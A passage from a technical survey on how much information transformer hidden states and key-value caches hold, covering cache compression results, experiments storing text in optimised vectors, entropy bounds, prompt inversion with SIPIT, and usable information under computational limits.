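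The figure of 1,700 bits doesn't count the information in the original tokens, which DCKV's decoder uses to predict part of each entry. This omission has a limited effect, because the prediction and another refinement together saved only 12% to 16% of the bytes. The figure also excludes the first 4 and last 128 tokens, which DCKV, like KVTC, leaves uncompressed. Staniszewski and Łańcucki found that compressing those tokens could make accuracy collapse at high compression.

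The biggest omission is the fixed-size memory of the other 18 layers, which DCKV keeps exactly. It takes 9.84 MiB, or about 22,000 bits per token for the average prompt in the shorter version of RULER. That is 13 times the size of the compressed entries, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model relied on it.

### Counting directions instead of bits

Some researchers instead estimate how many dimensions a model really uses. Qasim and colleagues did this with the matrices that produce queries and keys. For each attention head, they multiplied the two into a single matrix, which determines how strongly any two hidden states attend to each other. They then split the matrix into independent directions and counted how many it took to reach 90% of its spectral energy, the sum of the directions' squared strengths. In Gemma 3-4B a typical head needed 70 of a possible 256. (They call the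 figure a median in one place and a mean in another.)

The 27% figure measures a head's weights, so it doesn't show that a hidden state uses only 27% of its dimensions. Another head or the feedforward step may use a direction that this head doesn't. We also can't tell from the weights which hidden states occur in practice.

Even for a single head, dropping the remaining directions can greatly change a model's output. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value matrices of two very small models from 64 directions to 32, which kept more than 95% of the spectral energy. At most 15% of the tokens the compressed models generated matched those from the original models. Matching tokens is a harsh test because one changed token can alter everything after it, but the models' predicted probabilities also moved very far from the originals.

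KVTC also drops many directions but still works well. It chooses which to drop by how much real keys and values vary, using all layers together, and it can store a weak direction coarsely instead of removing it. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) also accounts for the model's actual inputs, and it reports that keys and values typically have a lower effective rank than the head dimension allows.

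Converting a count of directions into bits requires knowing how many bits each direction holds. Seventy directions would hold 140 bits at 2 bits each and 560 bits at 8 bits each, and the 90% threshold gives no reason to prefer either figure.

### Why the estimates differ

The compression results range from hundreds of thousands of bits per token to a few hundred:

| Method | Model | Bits per number | Bits per cache entry | Effect on scores |
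|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 229,000 | none on LongBench |
| TurboQuant | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 164,000 | −0.6 on LongBench |
| TaSQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 82,000 | −4.7 on six general tests |
| KVTC | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.8 | 52,000 | less than 1 point on five tests |
| DCKV | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.28 | 1,700 | −0.6 on RULER |
| DCKV | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.10 | 600 | −4.6 on RULER |

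Some of the range comes from the models, since Qwen3.5-2B's cache entry has less than a tenth as many numbers as Llama's before any compression. The methods also have different constraints. TurboQuant has to compress each vector as soon as the model produces it, without first being tuned on the model's data. KVTC and DCKV compress a finished cache for storage, so they can take longer and use patterns learned from sample texts.

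All these figures are upper bounds on the number of bits the tests required. Even if scores hold steady at 52,000 bits, a better compressor might preserve them with far fewer. A drop in scores doesn't prove that the model needed the larger number, because the compressor may have kept the wrong bits. With unlimited computation, the figure could in principle be as low as the token's own entropy, a few bits, which is Magarshak's bound once the earlier entries are known.

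The results also concern keys and values, so they don't carry over directly to the hidden state. The final hidden state has to determine the probabilities of the next token, and it never enters the cache. A hidden state at a middle layer is used to compute that layer's keys and values, but it is also an input to the layers above at the same position, so it may have to contain information that is never retrieved from the cache for later tokens.

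In a test that bears more directly on the hidden state, Domb and colleagues stored the weights and cache of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits per number and ran its matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers. Perplexity rose only from 7.16 to 7.50. The model's matrices can therefore work with inputs at half the usual precision, or about 33,000 bits for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The test doesn't show how precisely the residual stream's running total has to be stored, or how many of those bits differ meaningfully from one text to another. Researchers can measure what a vector can hold more directly by storing a known text in it and checking how much of the text a model can read back.

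## How much text can one vector store and give back?

A single input vector can make an 8-billion-parameter model reproduce about 1,500 tokens of a book almost without error. That is nearly 5,000 bits of information, or 7% of the vector's raw capacity. Researchers find the vector for each text through a long search. Networks trained to produce vectors in one pass have stored about 10 to 40 tokens per vector.

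### Searching for the vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the longest text that one vector can hold. They froze the weights of a trained language model. They then placed one extra vector, filled with random numbers and as wide as a token's embedding, in front of a text. The model predicted each token of the text from this vector and the text's earlier tokens.

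The researchers calculated how to change each number in the vector to make the correct tokens more likely, adjusted them all slightly that way, and repeated this up to 5,000 times. This is gradient descent, the method that trains a model's weights, but here it changes only the vector. Each text needs its own vector, and finding one for a long text took 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

They then tried longer and longer texts, 50 at each length. The model succeeded at a length if its top prediction was correct for more than 99% of the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with up to 1,568 tokens from old books and failed at the next length tested, 2,048. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so its success didn't depend on having seen the books in training. It reached 792 tokens when the words were drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

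The vector occupies the slot where a token's embedding normally goes, which is also where Coconut inserts a final hidden state.

### Counting the stored information in bits

A count of tokens gives the vector credit for words the model could have guessed without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information gain, the fall in the text's total cross-entropy:

information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

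Each H is the sum of the surprisals of all the tokens. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 without the vector, the token's surprisal is 3 bits. If adding the vector raises that probability to nearly 1, the gain is almost 3 bits. A token that already has a probability of 0.99 without the vector can add only about 0.01 bits.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was 4,866 bits on book text and 4,541 bits on random words. The model reproduced only half as many random tokens, but each was harder to predict, so the totals in bits were similar. Texts with a total cross-entropy below a certain level came out perfectly. For longer texts, the vector removed roughly the same number of bits each time. A vector thus seems to have a nearly fixed budget of bits for a given model, whatever the text. (The older Pythia models were an exception, with higher gains on random words.)

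### How much of the raw capacity this uses

For Llama 3.1 8B, a gain of 4,866 bits is 7.4% of the vector's raw capacity of 65,536 bits, or 1.2 bits per dimension. It would take about 290 tokens to carry as much, even at the full 17 bits each, and about 3,900 to match the raw capacity.

Kuratov and colleagues report a higher utilisation, 28%, because they count tokens instead of bits. With the vector, the model gets an average of 1,094 more tokens of book text right, and they divide this by the number of 17-bit tokens that would fill the vector, about 3,860. But the extra book tokens account for only about 4.4 bits each, so the utilisation in bits is 7%.

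The vector does not save storage space. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the 1,568 tokens take up about 20% less space as plain text than as a vector. A standard compression method using the predictions of Pythia-160M, a very small model, shrinks plain book text almost sevenfold. The vector's advantage is that the model can read it at a single position.

Some of the capacity goes unused because different vectors can produce the same text, so a vector can distinguish fewer texts than its size suggests. When the researchers started the search from different random numbers, they got very different vectors for the same text, often no more alike than vectors for different texts.

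Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen, or 14 times as many. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, reaching its maximum input length.

### Getting every token right

The 99% test is easier than it sounds because it uses teacher forcing. The model sees the correct earlier tokens at every step, even where it predicted them incorrectly. When a model generates freely, it has to continue from its own mistakes.

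*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with free generation. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.1% with teacher forcing but reproduced only 0.4% of the text on its own. It almost always got the first or second token wrong, and the rest of the output then diverged from the original.

Another comparison in the same paper gives a free-generation score of 40% for the same model and length. The scores differ because the searches reached different accuracies. In the first test, an accuracy of 99.1% left about 15 errors per text. In the second, accuracy was 99.96%, or less than one error per text on average. Many texts then had no errors and were reproduced in full, while others failed, which explains the standard deviation of 49 points. A third run had about four errors per text and scored 1.3%. The paper doesn't explain why the runs ended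 at different accuracies. In the first test, all three Llama models finished just above 99%, which suggests that the search stopped as soon as it met the old criterion.

Progressive cramming sets a stricter target. It starts with a single token and adjusts the vector until the model predicts that token. It then adds the next token and continues from the same vector, stopping when it can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with a gain of 4,391 bits. Tokens with higher surprisal tended to need more steps, which supports using bits to measure what a vector holds.

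The researchers improved the search by also keeping the hidden states in the first four layers close to those for the ordinary text. This raised the average to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits, or 8.6% of the raw capacity. Since a better search finds vectors that hold more, all these figures are lower limits on what the model could read from the best possible vector.

Even a perfect score with teacher forcing doesn't guarantee perfect free generation. The paper's main comparison lists 100% for both, but an appendix reports that free generation recovered only about 68% to 70% of the text. The search accepts a token as soon as its score is slightly above the runner-up's. During free generation, the software adds up the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can put the runner-up ahead.

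Making the software calculate the same way it did during the search restored most of the lost tokens. The researchers could also require a clear lead for every token, but then the vector held less. In the basic setup with the strictest required lead, Llama 3.1 8B freely generated 588 tokens without error. A variant that restricted the search to fewer dimensions reached 702 with the same required lead. The measured capacity therefore depends partly on how much numerical noise the stored text has to withstand, as the formula for noisy channels suggests.

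### Capacity depends on the model that reads the vector

Vectors of the same size hold very different amounts for different models. These are the results of Kuratov and colleagues for book text:

| Model | Width | Longest text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 1,901 | 0.93 |
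| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

Three of the models have a width of 2,048, so their vectors have the same raw capacity. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than Pythia-1.4B, recovered 2.7 times as many bits. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the newer models use more of the vector because they are better trained.

Tarasov and colleagues tested the effect of depth by keeping only the first few layers of a model and briefly retraining what was left. The table gives the average number of tokens that each version reproduced perfectly with teacher forcing:

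| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Capacity grew with depth, except that SmolLM2-1.7B had a higher capacity with 8 layers than with all 24, possibly because only the shortened versions had the extra training. In a separate test with three SmolLM2 models cut to 8 layers, capacity rose from 42 tokens at a width of 576 to 429 at a width of 2,048. The paper's conclusion that depth and size both raise capacity is true within the Qwen3 and SmolLM2 families, but SmolLM3-3B held less than the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B at every depth tested.

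A model doesn't need much skill at language to read a stored text. When the researchers replaced all the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones, the search still found vectors that stored 148 tokens, compared with 335 for the intact model. The calculated information gain was 4,396 bits, or about 30 per token, which is more than any token from an ordinary vocabulary can carry. It was so high because the randomized model gave the correct tokens extremely low probabilities without the vector. Information gain therefore measures stored content fairly only if the model predicts reasonably well on its own.

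The same paper includes a test closer to the KV cache, in which the researchers optimised a separate vector for every layer instead of one vector at the input. Llama 3.2 1B then reproduced 4,096 tokens perfectly, about ten times as many as with a single input vector, using 16 times as many numbers. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 8,192 tokens, and its limit is unknown because the next test ran out of memory.

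### Reading the whole text in one pass

In these experiments, the model reads the vector over many forward passes, and each correct token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. They optimised two vectors, *e* and *m*, and gave the frozen model an input containing *e* once, followed by copies of *m*:

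[e, m, m, …, m]

For a text of N tokens, the input has N positions, and the model has to produce all N tokens in a single forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 724 tokens of book text with at least 99% accuracy. The input had to contain two different vectors. When the researchers repeated a single vector at every position, Llama 3.2 1B couldn't reliably reproduce even two tokens.

The 724 tokens contained about 1,660 bits, measured by the model's own token-by-token predictions, or about 2,400 if the paper uses natural logarithms (it doesn't give the base). With the same number of vectors, token-by-token generation typically recovered about twice as much information as the other method from ordinary prose, and about the same amount from random words.

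This is probably because prose is easy to predict from the words just before it, but a model that produces every token at once can't see those words. The two vectors therefore have to specify words the model could otherwise have guessed. Consistent with this, texts the model had written itself were no easier to store than other prose.

The vectors that reproduce text best don't look like ordinary representations of meaning. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) tried to make *e* resemble a sentence embedding, a vector from another model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. A weak constraint left the two vectors almost unrelated, and a strong one made the reproduced text much less accurate. Requiring only that similar texts get similar vectors worked better and preserved accuracy, so storing a text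 exactly doesn't rule out some organisation by meaning.

### What else a model can do with a stored text

Tarasov and colleagues found that a vector optimised to reproduce a text interfered with other tasks, which suggests that a model can't use a stored text as flexibly as a written one. They used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. For each question, they optimised a vector to reproduce the passage and placed it in front of the passage itself. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still there.

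Removing the passage and leaving only the vector lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy from 52% to 35% on HellaSwag and from 69% to 31% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The vector contained enough information to reproduce the text, but the model could make little use of it to choose an answer.

The largest effect was on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, for which the model had to write its answers. Llama 3.1 8B normally scored 63%. With a vector that encoded both the worked examples and the question, it produced no valid answers. With a vector that encoded only the examples, it scored 48%. With a random vector it still scored 63%, so an unfamiliar vector alone does little harm. The lack of valid answers may overstate the damage, because the search had optimised the vector to make the model repeat the prompt, and the model may have been repeating the question instead of answering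 it.

The researchers then blocked attention to the vector in some layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored Llama's normal accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the stored text. Blocking it only in the later layers, where the model attended to it most, had little effect on accuracy or reproduction. Attention to the vector in the early layers therefore both retrieves the text and disrupts other tasks.

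These experiments show that a vector can hold thousands of bits of readable content, but not that a model produces such vectors when it processes text normally. The search is given the exact text to reproduce and can adjust the vector thousands of times, whereas an ordinary forward pass computes each hidden state once. The model is also trained to predict the next tokens, not to reproduce a long text from one vector.

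### Vectors written by a trained network

An encoder is a network that learns to turn any text into vectors without a new search for each text. In February 2025, Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by encoders at about 10 tokens per vector, roughly 1/150 of their own record.

Later encoders have narrowed the gap. *Cosmos* (2025) reports perfect reconstruction of 512-token Wikipedia passages from 16 vectors, or 32 tokens per vector. In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to encode a document as 32 vectors and a 3-billion-parameter model to decode them. Accuracy was 98.7% at about 30 tokens per vector and 93.3% at nearly 40. The optimised vectors for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B still held roughly 30 to 50 times as much text per vector, even though those models were not trained to decode them.

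Book text contains about 3 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B. If the same is true of the documents Liu and Qiu used, 30 tokens contain about 90 bits. This is a small fraction of the 4,866 bits found by direct search, but five times the most one token can carry.

Two studies tested Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. Kuratov and colleagues found that the model could reproduce 96 tokens from a single optimised vector. Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, used the same model as an encoder and trained it with a smaller network that reconstructed text from its vectors. In texts of 16 tokens or more, the smaller network could recover an unbroken run of only about 7 to 11 tokens from one vector. Vector size doesn't explain this roughly tenfold gap, but the weaker network Li used to reconstruct the text may explain part of it.

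Models recovered less information when they used the vectors for tasks other than reconstructing the text. Li trained separate models to use the vectors directly, and they could reliably identify a text's topic but struggled to extract exact details. Liu and colleagues likewise note that how much information is usable depends on the encoder as well as the reader.

A frozen model can make good use of vectors designed for it. *LatentPress* (2026) trains a small network to write vectors that a larger, frozen model reads in place of a conversation or document. On LongMemEval, a test of questions about long conversations, the model scored 50.4% with one vector for every 7.7 tokens, 49.0% with the full text, and 18.4% with written summaries. On questions about long documents, the model did at least as well with the vectors as with the full text at 4 to 8 tokens per vector, but worse at 16.

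At 3 bits per token, eight tokens contain about 24 bits. So the text each vector replaced without loss of accuracy held little more information than the theoretical maximum for one token.

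## Does a hidden state contain anything that the text so far does not?

In Shannon's sense, a hidden state contains no information that the text so far does not. A transformer with fixed weights computes every hidden state and cache entry from the tokens by a fixed rule, so anyone with the text and the model can compute them too. But a reader that can't do enough computation may learn things from a hidden state that it couldn't get from the text.

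### The tokens determine the vectors

Magarshak puts the point as a lemma about the cache. If t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens up to position *i* and KVᵢ is the cache entry at that position, then

KVᵢ = F(t₁, …, tᵢ)

for some fixed function F. Looking up embeddings, multiplying by matrices and computing attention weights involve no chance, so the same text always gives the same entry. The same goes for the hidden state at any layer. Given the text, its entropy is zero.

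It follows that a hidden state *h* can't reveal more than the text does about anything else. If Y is something a reader wants to know, such as the answer to a question, then

I(h; Y) ≤ I(text; Y)

By the data processing inequality, no computation on a message can increase the Shannon information it carries about something else.

Sampling a token is the only random step in generating text. Later forward passes depend on the random draw only through the token it selected, so the text records everything about the draw that can affect them. Papamichalis and Ruane's average implies 810 bits for a thousand tokens of reasoning, and all of them therefore come from the sampler. A latent reasoner such as Coconut doesn't sample while it feeds vectors back as input, so its chain of vectors adds no Shannon information to the question, however long the chain gets.

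Rounding errors on real hardware depend on the order of operations, so the text so far does not completely determine the hidden state. *AnchorKV* reports that processing the same text in two pieces instead of one shifted a model's scores for the next token by up to 1.25, enough to change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 3.5. A hidden state therefore contains traces of how the software split up the work, but these carry no information about the subject of the text.

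### Why a new cache entry has only a few bits of entropy

Magarshak uses the lemma to limit how much each new cache entry can add to the earlier ones:

H(KVᵢ | KV₁, …, KVᵢ₋₁) ≤ H(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the earlier entries determine the earlier tokens. In the first layer, a key is the token's embedding multiplied by a fixed matrix, and in practice different tokens get different keys, so someone with the cache could identify each earlier token from its entry. Knowing the earlier entries is therefore equivalent to knowing the earlier tokens.

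Once the earlier tokens are known, the new entry in the key-value cache depends only on the new token. If that token has four equally likely values, the entry has at most four possible values and at most 2 bits of entropy, even though each value is a list of 65,536 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

At a perplexity of 10 to 20, the limit is 3.3 to 4.3 bits per entry. The first step of the proof makes this limit exact, although Magarshak describes it as loose in some cases. The new token can be recovered from the new entry, so the two must have the same entropy. For a text of a thousand tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's cache occupies about a billion bits and contains the same few thousand bits of information as the text.

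Magarshak compares this limit with the 3 bits per number that TurboQuant needs. In a model with 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 dimensions, TurboQuant's cache takes 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 3, or 3.9 million, bits per token. That is 914,000 times as much as 4.3 bits. (Llama 3.3 70B has an eighth as many KV heads, so its ratio would be about 114,000.)

The ratio compares a compressed cache with a compressed text. Magarshak proposes to predict each cache entry by averaging the entries that the most likely next tokens would produce, and to store only the difference between the prediction and the real entry. But computing each of those candidate entries takes a forward pass. With 20 candidates, reading the cache back would mean running the model 20 times per token. A single pass with the actual token gives the exact entry, so there is no difference to store.

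The simplest way to approach the limit is therefore to keep the text and rerun the model. Even an uncompressed list of token IDs, at 17 bits each, is 231,000 times smaller than the TurboQuant cache. Magarshak gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 4,300 bits per token for a practical version of the method, about 250 times the size of that list. None of this helps with the usual reason for compressing a cache, which is to save memory without reprocessing the text.

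### Rebuilding the cache from hidden states

In 2026, Qasim and colleagues tested whether the key-value cache contains anything that the hidden states don't. They recorded the hidden state entering each layer, multiplied it by that layer's key and value matrices, and compared the results with the cache. In five models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, every number matched to the last bit.

In another test, six models generated 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by rerunning the whole text for every new token. The software always chose the most likely token, so sampling couldn't cause a difference. Both methods produced the same tokens, but rerunning the text took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

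In another test, researchers replaced the hidden states for a question about the language spoken in France with those for "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as for the original question about Australia. This worked at every layer. The hidden states at one layer, taken together, therefore determine everything the model computes from them afterwards.

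The exception was Gemma 3-4B, in which 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In those layers the rebuilt values were exact but the keys were not, and running the model without its cache reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag from 49% to 25%, the same as guessing. *AnchorKV*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, traces the problem to missing information about each token's position. Also storing the position, which takes four bytes per token, made the keys exact.

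Qasim and colleagues also claim that one vector per token can serve all layers. In Gemma 3-4B, a 5 KB vector would then replace a 136 KB cache entry. Their exact match doesn't support this claim, because they rebuilt each layer's keys and values from the hidden state entering that layer. Storing a separate vector for each of the 34 layers would take 170 KB, more than the cache entry.

*AnchorKV* tested reusing a stored vector at other layers without running the layers in between. The resulting keys and values were wrong in all 34 tests. To get the right ones from a single vector per token, the software has to run the text's vectors through every layer except the last. In Gemma 3-4B, this took about 90% of the time needed to process the text from scratch.

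A vector that serves all layers also has to come from before the first layer. At that point it is the token's embedding, which the software can look up from the token's number. The 5 KB vector therefore holds no more information than an 18-bit number, and the method again amounts to keeping the text and rerunning the model. *AnchorKV* compromises by storing vectors at a few layers and rerunning only the layers between them.

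### Do different texts always give different hidden states?

Even if the hidden states contain nothing beyond the text, they might contain less. The whole key-value cache contains all of the text, because the first-layer keys identify each token. It is less obvious whether the single hidden state at the last position does, because it has a fixed size however long the text is, and some of a transformer's operations can turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for example, discards a vector's length.

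Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts lead to different final hidden states at the last position. The result holds with probability one for a model that starts from random weights.

In the proof, the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states is a function of the model's weights, and the hidden states are identical wherever this function is zero. The function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the transformer's operations are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

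The distance can't be zero for all weights, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for instance, an attention head at the last position can attend almost entirely to that token. So collisions occur only on a set of weights with no volume, and random weights have zero probability of being in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent steps can deform a region of possible weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set without any, so the probability of a collision is still zero after training. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability that any two of them collide is also zero.

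You can still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the proof to the hidden states at every layer and to other smooth training methods. The extended proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are common in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models, using a threshold of a millionth. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, compared the last hidden states for all 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

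In a second test, they took ten prompts with very similar hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3-1B this gave 343 billion pairs to compare, and again they found no collisions.

These tests are easy to pass. If each of the 100,000 prompts got a random 40-bit label, the expected number of pairs with the same label would be 5 billion divided by 2⁴⁰, or about 0.005. A hidden state that contained only a 40-bit fingerprint of the text could therefore pass the first test, even though nobody could reconstruct the text from it.

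### Recovering a prompt with SIPIT

Trying to recover the prompt from hidden states is a better test of what they contain. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with the SIPIT algorithm, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

SIPIT works from left to right, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries a candidate for the first token, runs the model and compares the resulting hidden state with the recorded one. When they match, it keeps that token and moves to the next position. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to find promising candidates sooner.

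The SIPIT algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Recovery took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. This took about nine minutes per prompt, although SIPIT tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary on average.

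Storing or sending the hidden states for a whole text is therefore in effect storing or sending the text itself. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat the hidden states the same way as the text.

But SIPIT gets a vector for every token and has to identify only one token from each, which takes at most 17 bits. It doesn't recover a whole prompt from the last vector. The proof implies that this is possible in principle, but doing it efficiently remains an open problem.

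### What changes with 16-bit numbers

The proof treats the weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision. In a real model, a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. If prompts can be long enough, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share the same hidden state.

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 2^16.97. A hidden state vector has 65,536 bits, so possible prompts begin to outnumber possible vectors at 65,536 / 16.97 tokens, or about 3,860. At the model's maximum prompt length of about 128,000 tokens, an average of 2^(2.1 million) prompts would have to share each possible vector.

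Nearly all of these prompts are strings of random tokens that nobody would write. At about 3 bits per token, plausible texts wouldn't outnumber the vectors until they were about 22,000 tokens long. This assumes that the model could use every possible pattern of bits. Kuratov and colleagues recovered an average of 4,866 bits from optimised vectors. If the model's vectors could hold only that much information, the limit would be about 1,600 tokens.

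Rounding hidden states coarsely enough produces collisions. Using a collection of 100,000 texts, von Strauss found none in Llama 3.1 8B with 16 or 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

The paper also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. If the permitted values are δ apart, rounding moves each number by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector of *d* numbers by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can't merge if each moves by less than half the distance between them. If the closest pair is a distance *m* apart, there are therefore no collisions when

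δ < m / √d

For 4,096 numbers, the step has to be smaller than 1/64 of the distance between the closest pair. In the deeper layers, the 4-bit rounding step was too large. The test set one step for each layer based on the layer's largest number, so outliers made the rounding coarser for all the other numbers. A better rounding method would probably have caused fewer collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, but they didn't round its hidden states.

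### What a reader with limited computing power can use

Shannon's measures assume a reader that can carry out any calculation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this ideal reader with a limited one. Their definition starts with a set 𝒱 of prediction methods available to the reader, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Each method *f* assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown Y, either with a message X or without one. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any of these methods can achieve:

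H𝒱(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y), over all f in 𝒱

The usable information in the message is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | no message) − H𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 includes every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Usable information can't be negative, because the definition lets the reader ignore the message.

Xu and colleagues use a message encrypted with RSA as an example. To a reader with the public key, the encrypted and original versions contain the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic. But a language model that can't break the encryption gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version.

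Decryption is a fixed calculation, so it can't add Shannon information. But it can greatly increase usable information, which means the data processing inequality doesn't hold for readers with limited computing power.

Usable information also depends on the direction of the computation. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product is hard. The difference is milder for text and hidden states. A model computes the hidden states from the text in one forward pass, while SIPIT recovers the text from the hidden states by searching for one token at a time.

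A transformer's layers can therefore give a limited reader information that it couldn't extract from the text. They can also make information harder for some readers to extract. A person can understand the text but not a hidden state, and a small model may be unable to interpret a larger model's hidden states.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure that doesn't require a particular Y. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Its definition uses the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a given computing limit. The description includes both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. The information in the model is the epiplexity, and the unpredictable remainder is called time-bounded entropy. The area between a neural network's loss curve during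 training and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but a fast learner without the seed can't predict its bits. The string's time-bounded entropy is therefore high, and its epiplexity is low because the learner finds no pattern.

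Other calculations produce structure that a learner can use. DeepMind's AlphaZero received only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are short, yet the resulting network plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues use such cases to argue that computation can create information for computationally limited observers. Epiplexity applies to datasets, though, so it doesn't measure how useful a particular hidden state is to a particular reader.

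### When a hidden state already holds the answer

A made-up puzzle shows how this can happen. A text contains 50 tables, each listing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 in a random order. The solver takes the first number in the first table, finds the number at that position in the second table, and continues in the same way through the remaining tables. The number from the last table is the answer. Before seeing the text, a reader has 10 bits of uncertainty about the answer, since all 1,024 possibilities are equally likely.

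Suppose a model can do one lookup per layer. A model with 60 layers can solve the puzzle in one forward pass, and its hidden state after layer 50 can hold the answer. A second model has only 10 layers but can read the answer from that hidden state.

| What the smaller model receives | Shannon information about the answer (bits) | Usable information about the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 10 | 0 |
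| The hidden state | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With only the text, the smaller model gets through only the first ten tables. The other 40 could still lead to any of the 1,024 numbers, so its uncertainty remains 10 bits. The hidden state removes that uncertainty, even though the text determines everything in it.

The larger model could also write the answer, since ten bits fit within the limit for one token. That token could help the smaller model as much as the vector does. The vector has an advantage when there is more information to pass on. If the text contained 40 such puzzles and the larger model solved them all at once, the answers would total 400 bits. That is well below the thousands of bits researchers have recovered from a single optimised vector, but writing the answers would take at least 24 tokens, and more in ordinary notation.

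If the second model also had 60 layers, it could solve the puzzles from the text in one forward pass, so the hidden state would only save it time.

With 100 tables, even the larger model would run out of layers after 60 lookups. Since the cache can't carry results back to lower layers, the model would have to return its intermediate result to the first layer, either as a token or as a vector. A token would be enough for one puzzle, but for 40 puzzles at once the model would have to write out 400 bits of intermediate results before continuing, unless it had learned to put them all into one vector and read them back.

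## Does a model reason better when it feeds back vectors instead of tokens?

In the best comparisons from 2026, models with 1 to 27 billion parameters scored 0.5 to 6 points higher when vectors replaced some or all of their written reasoning. But in several other experiments, researchers replaced the vectors with random noise and got almost the same results, so the extra information a vector can carry may not explain the gains.

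### What reaches the next step

The sampled token enters at the first layer, while the cache lets each layer read only what the same layer computed at earlier positions. So the token is a bottleneck only for results that the upper layers computed and the lower layers need.

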